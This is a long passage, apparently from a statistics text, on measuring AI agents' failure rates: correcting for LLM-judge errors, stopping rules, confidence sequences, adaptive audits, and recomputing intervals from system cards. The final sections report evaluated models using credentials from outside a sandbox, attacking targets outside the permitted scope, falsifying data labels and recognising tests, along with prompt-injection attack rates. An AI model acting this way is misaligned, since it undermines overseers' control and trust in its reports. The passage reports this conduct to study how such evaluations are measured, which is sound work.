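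Suppose the tester has 10,000 judged trials, and on hand-marked trials the judge caught 45 of 50 failures and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 passes. Her corrected estimate of the failure rate is 1%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. About 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the judge's false-alarm rate, so a few hundred more hand-marked passes would narrow the interval, while another million judged trials would hardly change it.

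An evaluator might do better to ignore the judge and use only the human marks. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a smaller variance than the human marks alone, for a fixed number of hand-marked trials drawn at random. If a judge is right 95% of the time on passes and failures alike, the correction helps only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the failure rate has to be at least about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

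### A test that allows for the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relation into an acceptance test. The tester has a small set of trials that people have marked and a much larger set that only the judge has marked. She runs the judge on the small set as well, to estimate d and f. If θ₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, an agent exactly at that limit would get fail verdicts at a rate of

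r₀ = f + (d − f)θ₀

She certifies the agent if the share of fail verdicts in the large set is at least 1.645 standard errors below r₀. The standard error accounts for chance variation in the large set, uncertainty in d, and uncertainty in f, so a small hand-marked set makes the test stricter.

The guarantee is approximate, unlike that of the exact interval, although the paper describes it as holding for finite samples. The theorem limits the risk of certifying a bad model to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks as the sets grow. In simulations with 100 hand-marked trials, 10,000 judged ones and a limit of 25%, the test kept wrong certificates to about 5%, even with a very poor judge. But a poor judge makes good models fail the test more often. When the judge had a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test certified good models much more often than a test on the hand-marked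 trials alone. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, it had no such advantage.

Experiments on two collections of offensive comments and on a set of chatbot answers marked for safety gave similar results. In all of them, a test using the exact values of d and f would have done considerably better. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". A tester can narrow it if she can safely assume that, for instance, the detection rate is above 80%, but if that assumption is false, she may certify bad models too often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates from the same two kinds of data by constrained maximum likelihood.

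In one of the paper's examples, the test wrongly certified a small model that classified tweets as hate speech or not. The model was wrong 41% of the time, and the limit was 30%. In a hand-marked set of 25 tweets, the judge caught all 8 of the classifier's errors but also flagged 9 of its 17 correct answers, for an estimated false-alarm rate of 53%. That put r₀ at 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of the large set, so the classifier passed. A test with a 5% error rate will occasionally make this mistake. But the correction formula applied to the same numbers gives a failure rate of −17%. Anyone who calculated it should have seen from this impossible result that the 25 tweets were a misleading sample.

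Rare failures make this problem worse. If the flight agent fails 1% of the time, 37% of evaluations will have no failures among their 100 hand-marked trials, leaving the tester with no estimate of d. If there is one failure and the judge catches it, her estimate of d is 100%, and the formula gives that estimate zero uncertainty, for the same reason that the normal error bar has zero width after a run with no failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest exact bounds as future work.

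### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the hand-marked trials to measure how far off the judge is on average, then subtracts that error from the share of trials the judge flags. It doesn't estimate d and f. Suppose the judge has marked 10,000 bookings and flagged 288 of them.

1. The tester draws 500 of the 10,000 at random and has people mark them. They find 6 failures, or 1.2%.
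2. She looks up the judge's verdicts on the same 500. It flagged 16, or 3.2%, so it overstated the failure rate by 2 points.
3. She subtracts those 2 points from the judge's rate on all 10,000, which is 2.88%, and gets 0.88%.
4. She calculates the standard error from two sources, the variation in the judge's verdicts across the 10,000 and the variation in its errors across the 500.

If the judge caught 5 of the 6 failures, the standard error is 0.71 points. The human marks alone would have given 0.49 points, so the judge has made the estimate worse. A later version of the method, PPI++, fixes this with a weight λ:

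estimate = human rate on the 500 + λ × (judge's rate on all trials − judge's rate on the 500)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the value that minimizes the variance, here about 0.3. The estimate is then 1.1%, with a standard error of 0.42 percentage points. Without the judge, the tester would have needed about 660 hand-marked trials to get the same standard error, so the judge's 10,000 marks saved her about 160 human marks.

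Arawjo gives a formula for this saving. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, m hand-marked trials out of N are worth

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Arawjo advises using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, the level at which adding the judge is worth having about one and a half times as many human marks, and dropping it if ρ² is below 0.2. In the booking example ρ² is 0.25, which is between the two thresholds. When failures are rare, even a few false alarms keep the correlation low.

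In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered tests usually certified good models more often than their own test did, but their method shows the tester what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Both use normal approximations. With PPI++, if the hand-marked trials include no failures, the best weight is zero, and so are the estimated failure rate and its standard error, which leaves an interval with no width. The tester should then calculate the exact bound from the hand-marked trials instead.

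With only 15 to 50 hand-marked trials, the estimate of the weight λ is noisy, and PPI++ can do worse than the human marks alone. Arawjo's version resamples the marked trials, finds the share of resamples in which the judge gets at least half the weight, and moves λ towards that share. It also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. The corrected tests kept false positives close to 5% in a large set of simulations. But most of the pass-or-fail simulations used a pass rate of about 50%, so they are weak evidence about an agent that fails once in 100 bookings.

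### Why good agreement is not enough

Researchers often check a judge against a small sample marked by humans, report a measure of agreement, and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's raw verdicts. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the judge and human agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect".

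Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, so any significant difference was a false positive. For graded scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9 on several standard measures. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests still gave a false positive, when the rate should have been 5%.

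Kappa measures the judge's agreement with the true outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the judge makes more errors on one system than another. Suppose two versions of the flight agent both fail 5% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of failures for each. The judge's false-alarm rate is 1% on the first version and 3% on the second, which writes longer closing messages. The judge then gives fail verdicts on 5.5% of the first version's trials and 7.4% of the second's. Kappa for the two versions combined is 0.78. With 1,000 trials per version, an ordinary test finds a significant difference about 41% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always does.

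The same thing happened with real data. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On a random sample, the average agreed with trained human raters at a kappa of 0.66. A test on the raw scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected test (p = 0.31). These were graded scores, but a judge that is harsher on one topic could distort a pass-or-fail comparison just as easily.

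Perfect agreement in a small sample is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. If judge and human agree on all 30 of 30 trials, the judge could still be wrong on up to 9.5% of trials. If an agent fails 1% of the time, 74% of random samples of 30 trials contain no failures, and agreement on such a sample is no evidence that the judge can detect one. Prediction-powered inference treats a judge with perfect agreement in the sample as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented trials to the marked set, one with a false alarm and one with a missed failure, and disclosing them.

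### Which trials people mark, and how well

Prediction-powered inference needs the hand-marked trials to be a random sample of all the judged ones. Suppose the tester instead marks a convenient set in which half the trials are failures. The judge in the booking example would flag 46% of them, 4 points too few. The method would then add 4 points to the judge's overall rate of 2.9% and estimate a failure rate of 6.9% for an agent that fails 1% of the time. The correction formula still gives 1% because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it only needs d and f to be the same in both sets. If the tester has adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge agreed with the human marks, either method will underestimate the judge's errors. Arawjo recommends using separate data for tuning and at least 30 randomly chosen human marks per system, though 30 is far too few to measure how well a judge detects rare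 failures.

Even d and f may not carry over from one agent to another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three judges on web-browsing tasks that experts had also marked. On the shortest third of the runs, the judges wrongly failed 12% to 16% of the successful ones. On the longest third, they wrongly failed 52% to 82%. A careful agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than a hasty one. If the true error rates for an agent are d′ and f′, the corrected failure rate is off by

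[θ(d′ − d) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)] / (d − f)

For the booking judge, a false-alarm rate of 3% instead of 2% raises the estimate from 1% to 2.1%. In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that using a single correction for all four gave intervals with 1.6% coverage, even though they had calibrated the correction perfectly on average. A majority vote over several calls to the judge isn't a reliable fix, because it increases the error rate on runs that the judge usually gets wrong.

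Their remedy is to have people mark a random sample of every agent's trials, where each trial has a known probability of being chosen. These probabilities can differ between trials. Coverage in their benchmark was 94% to 95%. For the flight agent, the tester could check all 288 flagged bookings and a random 300 of the other 9,712. Suppose she finds 90 real failures among the flagged bookings and none among the rest. She would then estimate that 0.9% of the 10,000 bookings failed, and could say with 95% confidence that at most 1.9% did. If she had checked only the flagged bookings, as reviewers are tempted to do, she would have found the false alarms but none of the missed failures.

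All of these methods correct the judge towards the human marks, so errors in those marks carry over into the result. If the people who mark the bookings wrongly fail 1% of the good ones, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail about 2% of the time, however carefully the tester calibrates the judge. People often disagree on questions such as whether an answer is harmful, and Feng and colleagues leave that case to future work. Having two people mark each trial independently exposes careless mistakes, but not a badly written rule that both follow.

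## Stopping, retesting and selecting after seeing results

Even with correct verdicts and independent trials, the exact interval has its stated coverage only if the tester chooses the number of trials and the kind of interval before seeing any results. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that the flight agent fails less than 5% of the time. 59 trials without a failure are enough, because an agent that fails 5% of the time passes all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

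Suppose the agent fails 5% of the time, and the developer runs the test up to five times without changing anything. The chance that at least one attempt has no failures is 1 − (1 − 0.048)⁵, or about 22%. A developer who starts again after every failure, with no limit on attempts, needs only about 390 trials on average to get 59 passes in a row. The developer would then report "59 trials, no failures", but this describes only the last 59 trials. The chance is also 22% if the developer tests five versions of the agent whose changes don't affect the failure rate.

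A buyer who is willing to allow five attempts can say so beforehand and divide the 5% allowance among them. Each attempt then has to meet a 1% standard, which takes 90 clean trials instead of 59. If nobody agreed on a number of attempts, the developer should at least report them all. Five rounds with 4, 2, 3, 5 and 0 failures make 14 failures in 295 trials, and the upper bound is 7.3%. (Even that figure has no strict guarantee, because the developer stopped on a good round.)

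Extending a failed test causes the same trouble more slowly. Each test in this table is valid if the tester plans it alone, but here she moves on to the next whenever the agent fails the last:

| Trials so far | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 5% failure rate has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |

If a tester keeps retesting an agent until it passes, it is certain to pass eventually. People who repeatedly check a leaderboard as results come in do much the same thing. Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models in *Rank Confidence Sequences* and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Ranking methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

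### Stopping at the second failure

A stopping rule can change the interval even when the tester is honest. Suppose she had planned to run the flight agent until its second failure, and that failure came on trial 50. She still has 2 failures in 50, but the number of trials is now the random quantity. An agent that fails 10% of the time would reach its second failure after 20 trials on average, so 50 is longer than expected. The tail probability is the chance of needing 50 or more trials, which equals the chance of at most one failure in the first 49. At a 10% failure rate, that is 3.7%.

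With the number of trials fixed at 50, the corresponding p-value is 11.2%, so a tester who rejects at the 5% level would not reject a failure rate of 10% under this plan but would under the other. Switching from the fixed plan to the other lowers the one-sided upper bound from 12.1% to 9.3% and changes the two-sided interval from 0.5%–13.7% to 0.5%–10.9%.

The usual formula would do no harm in this case, because its bound of 12.1% is conservative. The rule in the table above is dangerous because it ends the test after good results and extends it after bad ones.

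### The likelihood principle

Many statisticians find it absurd that the tester's plan matters here, because she ran 50 trials and saw 2 failures either way. The plans differ only in what she would have done if the results had been different.

Mathematically, the objection starts from the probability of the data under each plan. If θ is the failure rate, this probability is 1,225 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸ with 50 trials fixed and 49 × θ²(1 − θ)⁴⁸ with a stop at the second failure. The first is 25 times the second whatever the value of θ, so the factor of 25 gives no reason to prefer one failure rate to another. The strong likelihood principle, as Mayo (2013) states it in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, holds that results with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same inference. Confidence intervals and p-values violate this principle because they depend on results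 that didn't occur.

A Bayesian with a fixed prior obeys the principle because the factor of 25 cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Some standard priors violate it, including the Jeffreys prior, which depends on the stopping plan. For a test that stops at a set number of failures, the Jeffreys prior adds half a pass and no failure. With 2 failures in 50 trials, the mean failure rate is then 4.0%, compared with 4.9% if the number of trials was fixed at 50. Mayo quotes Bayesians who use such priors and accept that they have to live with some violations.

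In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists are committed to the principle too, because it follows from two ideas that most of them accept, conditionality and sufficiency. Under conditionality, if a coin toss decides whether to use a precise instrument or a crude one, the analyst should judge the measurement by the instrument actually used. Under sufficiency, two results of one experiment should lead to the same inference if they differ only in ways that carry no information about the unknown rate. Birnbaum imagined that a coin had chosen between two plans such as the tester's. In that combined experiment, the two ways of getting 2 failures in 50 have proportional likelihoods, so they are equivalent by sufficiency. By conditionality, the analyst should then ignore the coin, so the two results are also equivalent under their separate plans.

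Mayo replies that the argument requires evaluating one result in two incompatible ways. The sufficiency step evaluates the result by averaging over both plans, which conditionality forbids. Dawid's *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) answers that Mayo's refutation fails because she gives conditionality a different meaning from Birnbaum's. Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no control over the probability of misleading conclusions.

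The main frequentist objection to the likelihood principle is that it ignores stopping rules that can guarantee a misleading result. In Mayo's example, an experimenter measures a quantity whose true value is zero and keeps sampling until the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. This is certain to happen eventually, and the experimenter can then report a "significant" result at the 5% level. Under the likelihood principle, the stopping rule makes no difference to the evidence those data provide.

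For an acceptance test, frequentists have the better case for taking the stopping rule into account. Coverage is a property of the whole procedure, including the decision about when to stop, and this matters particularly when the person deciding has an interest in the result. A reader with the complete record and her own prior can reasonably ignore the stopping rule. But a developer who hides four failed rounds can't justify it under any school of statistics, because leaving out data also changes the likelihood.

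### Choosing the kind of interval after seeing the count

A tester can also lose coverage without running extra trials. In an earlier example, coverage fell to 94.2% when she chose which side should get the 5% allowance after seeing the count. Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, found physicists doing something similar and called it "flip-flopping".

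Feldman and Cousins (1998) describe a Physicist X who measures a small quantity that can't be negative. If the result is less than three standard deviations above zero, X publishes a 90% upper limit. Otherwise, X publishes a two-sided 90% interval. Both come from standard tables, and either method has the stated 90% coverage if X chooses it before seeing the result. Suppose the true value is two standard deviations above zero. The upper limit is then below the true value in 10% of experiments, and the two-sided interval lies entirely above it in another 5%. X's published intervals therefore contain the true value in only 85% of experiments, not the stated 90%.

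The remedy is to use a single rule to choose the acceptance region for every candidate value. Feldman and Cousins rank results by a likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under the candidate value divided by its probability under the allowed value that fits it best. They add results from the highest ratio down until the region holds the required probability.

The same rule works for failure counts. With a candidate rate of 10% and 50 trials, one failure has a probability of 2.9%. The best-fitting rate for one failure, 2%, gives it a probability of 37.2%, so its ratio is 0.08. Ten failures are less probable, at 1.5%, but their best-fitting rate, 20%, gives them a probability of only 14.0%, so their ratio is 0.11. The rule therefore adds a count of 10 to the region before a count of 1. The region is 2 to 10 failures, compared with 1 to 9 for the exact test.

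With this rule, the 95% interval is 0% to 6.0% after no failures and 0.7% to 12.8% after 2. The tester never has to choose between an upper bound and a two-sided interval, because the lower limit automatically rises above zero as failures appear. The upper limits are slightly looser than the 5.8% and 12.1% she would have got by committing to one-sided bounds from the start. The difference is larger in the physicists' problem, where the 90% upper limit for a measurement of exactly zero rises from 1.28 to 1.64 standard deviations, which is the ordinary 95% limit.

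As with Blaker's interval, the candidate values that remain sometimes have a gap between them. Feldman and Cousins then report the whole range from the lowest remaining value to the highest, including the gap.

### Many categories, and the best of many

Evaluators often report a failure rate for each of many categories. Suppose the tester runs 50 bookings on each of 20 airlines' websites and reports an interval for each airline. If the intervals are independent and each has exactly 95% coverage, the chance that at least one misses its true rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance is lower for exact intervals, because their coverage is usually above 95%.

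The Bonferroni adjustment divides the 5% error allowance by the number of intervals, so each of the 20 needs 99.75% confidence. The chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is at most the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.25% = 5%, whether or not the categories are independent. For an airline with 2 failures in 50 trials, the interval widens by about half, from 0.5%–13.7% to about 0.1%–20%. With no failures in 50, the one-sided upper bound rises from 5.8% to 11.3%.

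To show that all 20 airlines have failure rates below 5%, the tester needs 117 trials without a failure for each airline, about twice the 59 needed when testing only one. With 400 categories, each would need roughly three times as many trials as a single category tested alone.

Some tables don't need the adjustment. A customer who books with only one airline cares about that airline's interval, which has 95% coverage however many others the tester prints. The adjustment matters when someone picks out a row after seeing the results. If the agent fails 4% of the time on all 20 airlines, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows 5 or more failures in 50 trials, and a report that named this airline as the agent's weak point would be mistaking chance for a real difference.

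Reporting only the best of several results is worse, because that result looks like good news. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts for the agent, each with a true failure rate of 10%, runs each one 50 times, and publishes the one with the fewest failures. There is about a 50% chance that the winner has at most one failure, which gives an ordinary 95% upper bound of 9.1% or less, below the true rate. The developer could apply a Bonferroni correction to all 20, but it usually takes fewer trials to run the winner again on new bookings and report only those results. That interval needs no adjustment if the developer does only one such rerun.

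### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A tester who wants to check results as they arrive and stop at any time can use a confidence sequence. It gives an interval after every trial, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true rate is at most 5%. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the method for evaluators who pay for each query and want to stop as soon as the estimate is accurate enough.

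Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build these sequences from imaginary bets. For each candidate failure rate m, the tester starts with one unit of money and bets against m before every trial. Her wealth after t trials is

wealth = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m))

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ sets the size and direction of each bet. She may choose each λ in the light of earlier trials, within limits that keep her out of debt. If m is the true rate, X − m averages zero, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then says that her wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. She rejects m as soon as it does. The rates she has not rejected form the confidence sequence, which makes it another case of inverting a test.

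Suppose m = 5% and she bets that the agent's failure rate is lower. If she stakes everything, each pass multiplies her wealth by 1/0.95 and the first failure leaves her with nothing. After 59 passes she has 20.6 units and rejects 5%, so this strategy is equivalent to the fixed test. If she stakes half instead, a pass multiplies her wealth by 1.026 and a failure halves it. She then needs 116 passes in a row rather than 59, but a failure no longer ends the test. Each failure adds about 27 to the number of passes she needs, and she can stop or continue at any point without invalidating the guarantee.

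This test may still be worth using. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% is almost certain to pass it eventually, after about 160 trials on average. The same agent would pass the 59-trial test only 55% of the time. A fixed-length test that it would pass 96% of the time needs 181 trials, with up to 4 failures allowed.

The half-stake multipliers are also the likelihood ratios of a 2.5% failure rate to a 5% one, which are 0.975/0.95 for a pass and 0.025/0.05 for a failure. They therefore give a measure of evidence that depends only on the likelihood and still has a guaranteed error rate under any stopping rule. This partly satisfies both sides of the dispute over the likelihood principle, although the tester has to choose her bets before seeing the trials they apply to.

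To get a full interval, she bets against every rate at once. One simple strategy is to forecast the chance of failure before each trial as (failures so far + 1)/(trials so far + 2). She then multiplies her wealth against each candidate by the forecast probability of what happened, divided by the candidate's probability of it. After k failures in n trials the product works out as

wealth against θ = 1 / [(n + 1) × Pr(k failures, if the rate is θ)]

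She therefore keeps every rate that gives the observed count a probability above 0.05/(n + 1).

| Result | Exact interval, trials fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 50 | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0.1% to 20.2% |
| 20 failures in 500 | 2.5% to 6.1% | 1.6% to 8.1% |

The confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as the exact interval after 50 trials and 1.8 times as wide after 500. Better bets can narrow the gap but not close it. The width of an ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bets that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest as a default give a width proportional to about √(log n / n), so the ratio of the sequence's width to the interval's grows without limit, though very slowly.

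Several groups now use such bets to evaluate language models. *CELEUS* (2026) chooses which items in a pool to evaluate and inverts betting tests to bound the pool's average risk. It reserves part of the error allowance for generalizing from that pool to the wider population. For leaderboards, Khosravi and Huo run one bet for each ordered pair of models and discard any ranking that the bets contradict. At a planned look halfway through a benchmark, their method confirmed about as many differences between models as the strongest fixed-sample method, even though it also allows early looks.

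### Audits that go looking for failures

So far the tester has chosen when to stop but has drawn her trials at random. Auditors of AI systems often choose the cases too, picking ones similar to those that have just failed. An auditor who finds that the flight agent mishandles multi-city trips will try more of them, so the share of failures in her sample depends on how she searched. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) conclude in the original version of *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that such an audit can't measure the average failure rate, and they ask what it can establish instead.

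They set up two opposing hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no sizeable group of cases does worse than a stated threshold, and rejecting it means that the system has a weak spot. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will find such a group within a set number of cases, and rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The betting construction suits the model's null because the auditor can choose each group and each bet after seeing earlier results. Suppose the buyer requires that no common type of booking fail more than 10% of the time. The auditor always bets that the type she is testing fails 30% of the time, so a failure triples her wealth and a pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9. She tries six ordinary trips, which all pass, and then eight multi-city trips, of which five fail. Her wealth is now 25 times its starting value, and she can reject the requirement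 after 14 trials. This rejection is valid even though the observed failure rate of 5 in 14 is not a useful estimate.

Zhou and colleagues improve on a fixed bet by adjusting the forecast failure rate as results come in. They also divide the starting money among bets that begin at different times, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak spot.

The auditor's null is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before the budget runs out, because until then the auditor could still find something. Their method starts betting against the auditor only once the budget runs out, which was after 40 cases in the main experiment.

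That experiment used 448 science questions from GPQA with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and each audit could use at most 250 cases. The automated auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after every answer to predict where the system would fail. With both improvements, it detected weak spots more often than with any other version of the bets, and far more often than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance did. An idealised auditor who already knew the weak spot could finish in 15 to 25 cases.

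A second experiment used the method to audit a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor concentrated on the categories with the lowest agreement, without prior information about which they were.

A rejection of the model's null is much stronger evidence than a passed audit. In the first experiment, the fixed-plan audits often passed systems that had a real weak spot because they were bad at finding it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites if the auditor is certain to find any weak spot eventually, and they note that many standard learning methods have this property. But this holds only as the number of cases grows without limit, so an auditor that would find the fault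 after 10,000 bookings can still pass the agent after 60.

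## How published AI evaluations report failure rates

Developers of large AI models usually describe how they tested each major release in a long document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, came out on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Readers can recompute some of the failure rates in both documents, but not others, because a necessary number is missing.

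| Test | Trials | Interval in the text or table | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmful requests about elections | 300 prompts | ± margin, except at 0% and 100% | Not stated |
| Anthropic: malicious requests to a coding agent | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | None | Pooled |
| Anthropic: attacks on an agent operating a computer | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | None | Rates per attempt and per scenario |
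| OpenAI: misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | None | One run per task for each model |
| OpenAI: bait planted in hard hacking problems | Not stated in the text | None | Not stated |

OpenAI also reports 95% confidence intervals for results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), but does not name the interval method alongside them.

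### A margin that disappears at 100%

On the election test, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time, with a margin of ± 0.66%. It doesn't explain the margin beside the table, but the margin can be reproduced from the counts. One harmful response in 300 has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.97, the value from Student's t-distribution for 300 observations, gives 0.66. The same calculation reproduces the ± 0.93% reported for another model, which refused 2 of 300 harmless requests. These margins are therefore the normal error bar with a multiplier of 1.97 instead of 1.96.

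This explains why the scores of 0% and 100% have no margin. Mythos 5, the previous model, scored 100% on the same test, and a reader could easily mistake that for the more certain result. If it answered each of the 300 prompts once, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

The gap is wider in tests with fewer trials. In one such test, a Claude model plays a user who may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic reports how often the tested model responds appropriately throughout the conversation. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 scored 94% (± 7%) and the older Fable 5 scored 100%, again with no margin. Anthropic doesn't give the number of conversations beside the table, but the margins are consistent with about 50. If there were 50, Fable 5.1 failed 3 and Fable 5 failed none, and the exact intervals for their failure rates are 1.3% to 16.5% and 0% to 7.1%. If the two models were equally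 likely to fail, all three failures would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the 50 conversations in the self-harm test may come from only five scenarios. That would be the case if the test works like a similar one on influence operations, for which Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios.

Working backwards from the margin of error doesn't always give a usable count of responses. Across all types of harmful request, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) without a system prompt, which fits about 3,600 independent responses. On claude.ai it scored 99.53% (± 0.08%), which fits about 28,000. Anthropic may have run the second test far more often or treated repeated runs differently, but readers can't tell which from the margins alone.

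### Recomputing results near zero

Several results do come with usable counts. The table gives failure rates, so a successful attack counts as a failure of the model.

| Published result | Exact 95% interval | Score 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, election requests: 1 in 300 | 0.01% to 1.84% | 0.06% to 1.86% |
| Fable 5.1, computer-use attacks: 2 in 2,800 attempts | 0.01% to 0.26% | 0.02% to 0.26% |
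| The same attacks: 2 in 14 scenarios | 1.8% to 42.8% | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, serious flags: 34 in 54,218 tasks | 0.043% to 0.088% | 0.045% to 0.088% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, serious flags: 73 in 54,218 tasks | 0.106% to 0.169% | 0.107% to 0.169% |

For the election test, the printed margin puts the failure rate between −0.3% and 1.0%. Both recomputed intervals have upper limits almost twice as high. The choice between the exact and score intervals hardly matters here, or elsewhere in the table, to a reader concerned about the worst case.

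The computer-use test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios and succeeded once in each of two scenarios. Anthropic reports both the success rate per attempt (0.07%) and the share of scenarios broken (2/14), which is better than most reporting because the two numbers measure different things. If the attempts were independent, the failure rate on these 14 scenarios is at most about 0.26%. But if the scenarios represent a wider population of scenarios, this attacker might be able to break anywhere from 2% to 43% of that population within 200 attempts per scenario.

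Fable 5.1 failed in fewer attempts than Claude Opus 5 but in more scenarios. It failed twice, in two different scenarios, while Opus 5 failed five times, always in the same one. Anthropic correctly calls the difference in attempts indistinguishable from noise. Two equally robust models would split seven failures at least this unevenly 45% of the time.

Anthropic is less careful with another pair of small counts. When its safety classifiers block a request, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. On an outside prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs that fell back to an older model and 4 of 5,471 that did not. Anthropic describes the rates as comparable and concludes that fallbacks don't degrade robustness on this benchmark. With only five successes in total, however, the results are compatible with a fallback rate eight times the other one. This is the fallacy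 of acceptance in a published report. In a separate coding test, attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that the fallback model served and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. (The classifier chose which requests went where, so part of that gap may come from the requests.)

OpenAI's main comparison is better supported. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model produce a new final turn, and used a language model to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73, which OpenAI reports as 53% fewer. If the flags are treated as independent, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from 29% to 70%. Because the two models worked on the same tasks, the interval might be narrower, but calculating it requires the number of tasks on which both were flagged, which the text doesn't give.

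The monitor's accuracy limits this result. If the monitor wrongly flagged one task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false alarms in 54,218 tasks, most of Astra's total. The comparison between the two models could still hold if the false alarms fell equally on both, but the 0.063% rate would be too high. OpenAI presents the simulation mainly as a signal about internal risk, because outside customers' tasks may differ.

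Small differences between reported failure rates are the most likely to be due to chance. In November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and tested it on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If each of 1,800 scenarios was run once, the exact intervals are about 2.4% to 4.0% for Mythos 5.2 and 2.5% to 4.2% for Opus 5.5. The difference between those two models could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large for that.

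### What a reader can't recover

Some evaluations report enough to work out the total number of failures, but not how those failures were spread across prompts. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, which can only mean 551 refusals and 59 failures in 610 runs. If the runs are treated as independent trials, the exact interval for the failure rate is 7.4% to 12.3%. If the model instead tends to treat a given prompt the same way every time, the evidence about new prompts is closer to 6 failures in 61, and the interval is 3.7% to 20.2%. Failure counts for each prompt would show where the model falls between these two cases.

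Two outside evaluations in OpenAI's card raise the same issue. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and found that it attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, which gives an exact interval of 0.05% to 1.4%. The effect is large, but the summary doesn't give the number of distinct challenges behind the samples. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. The second result gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.015%, but only for that task and that prompt. Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often expressed awareness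 that it was being tested.

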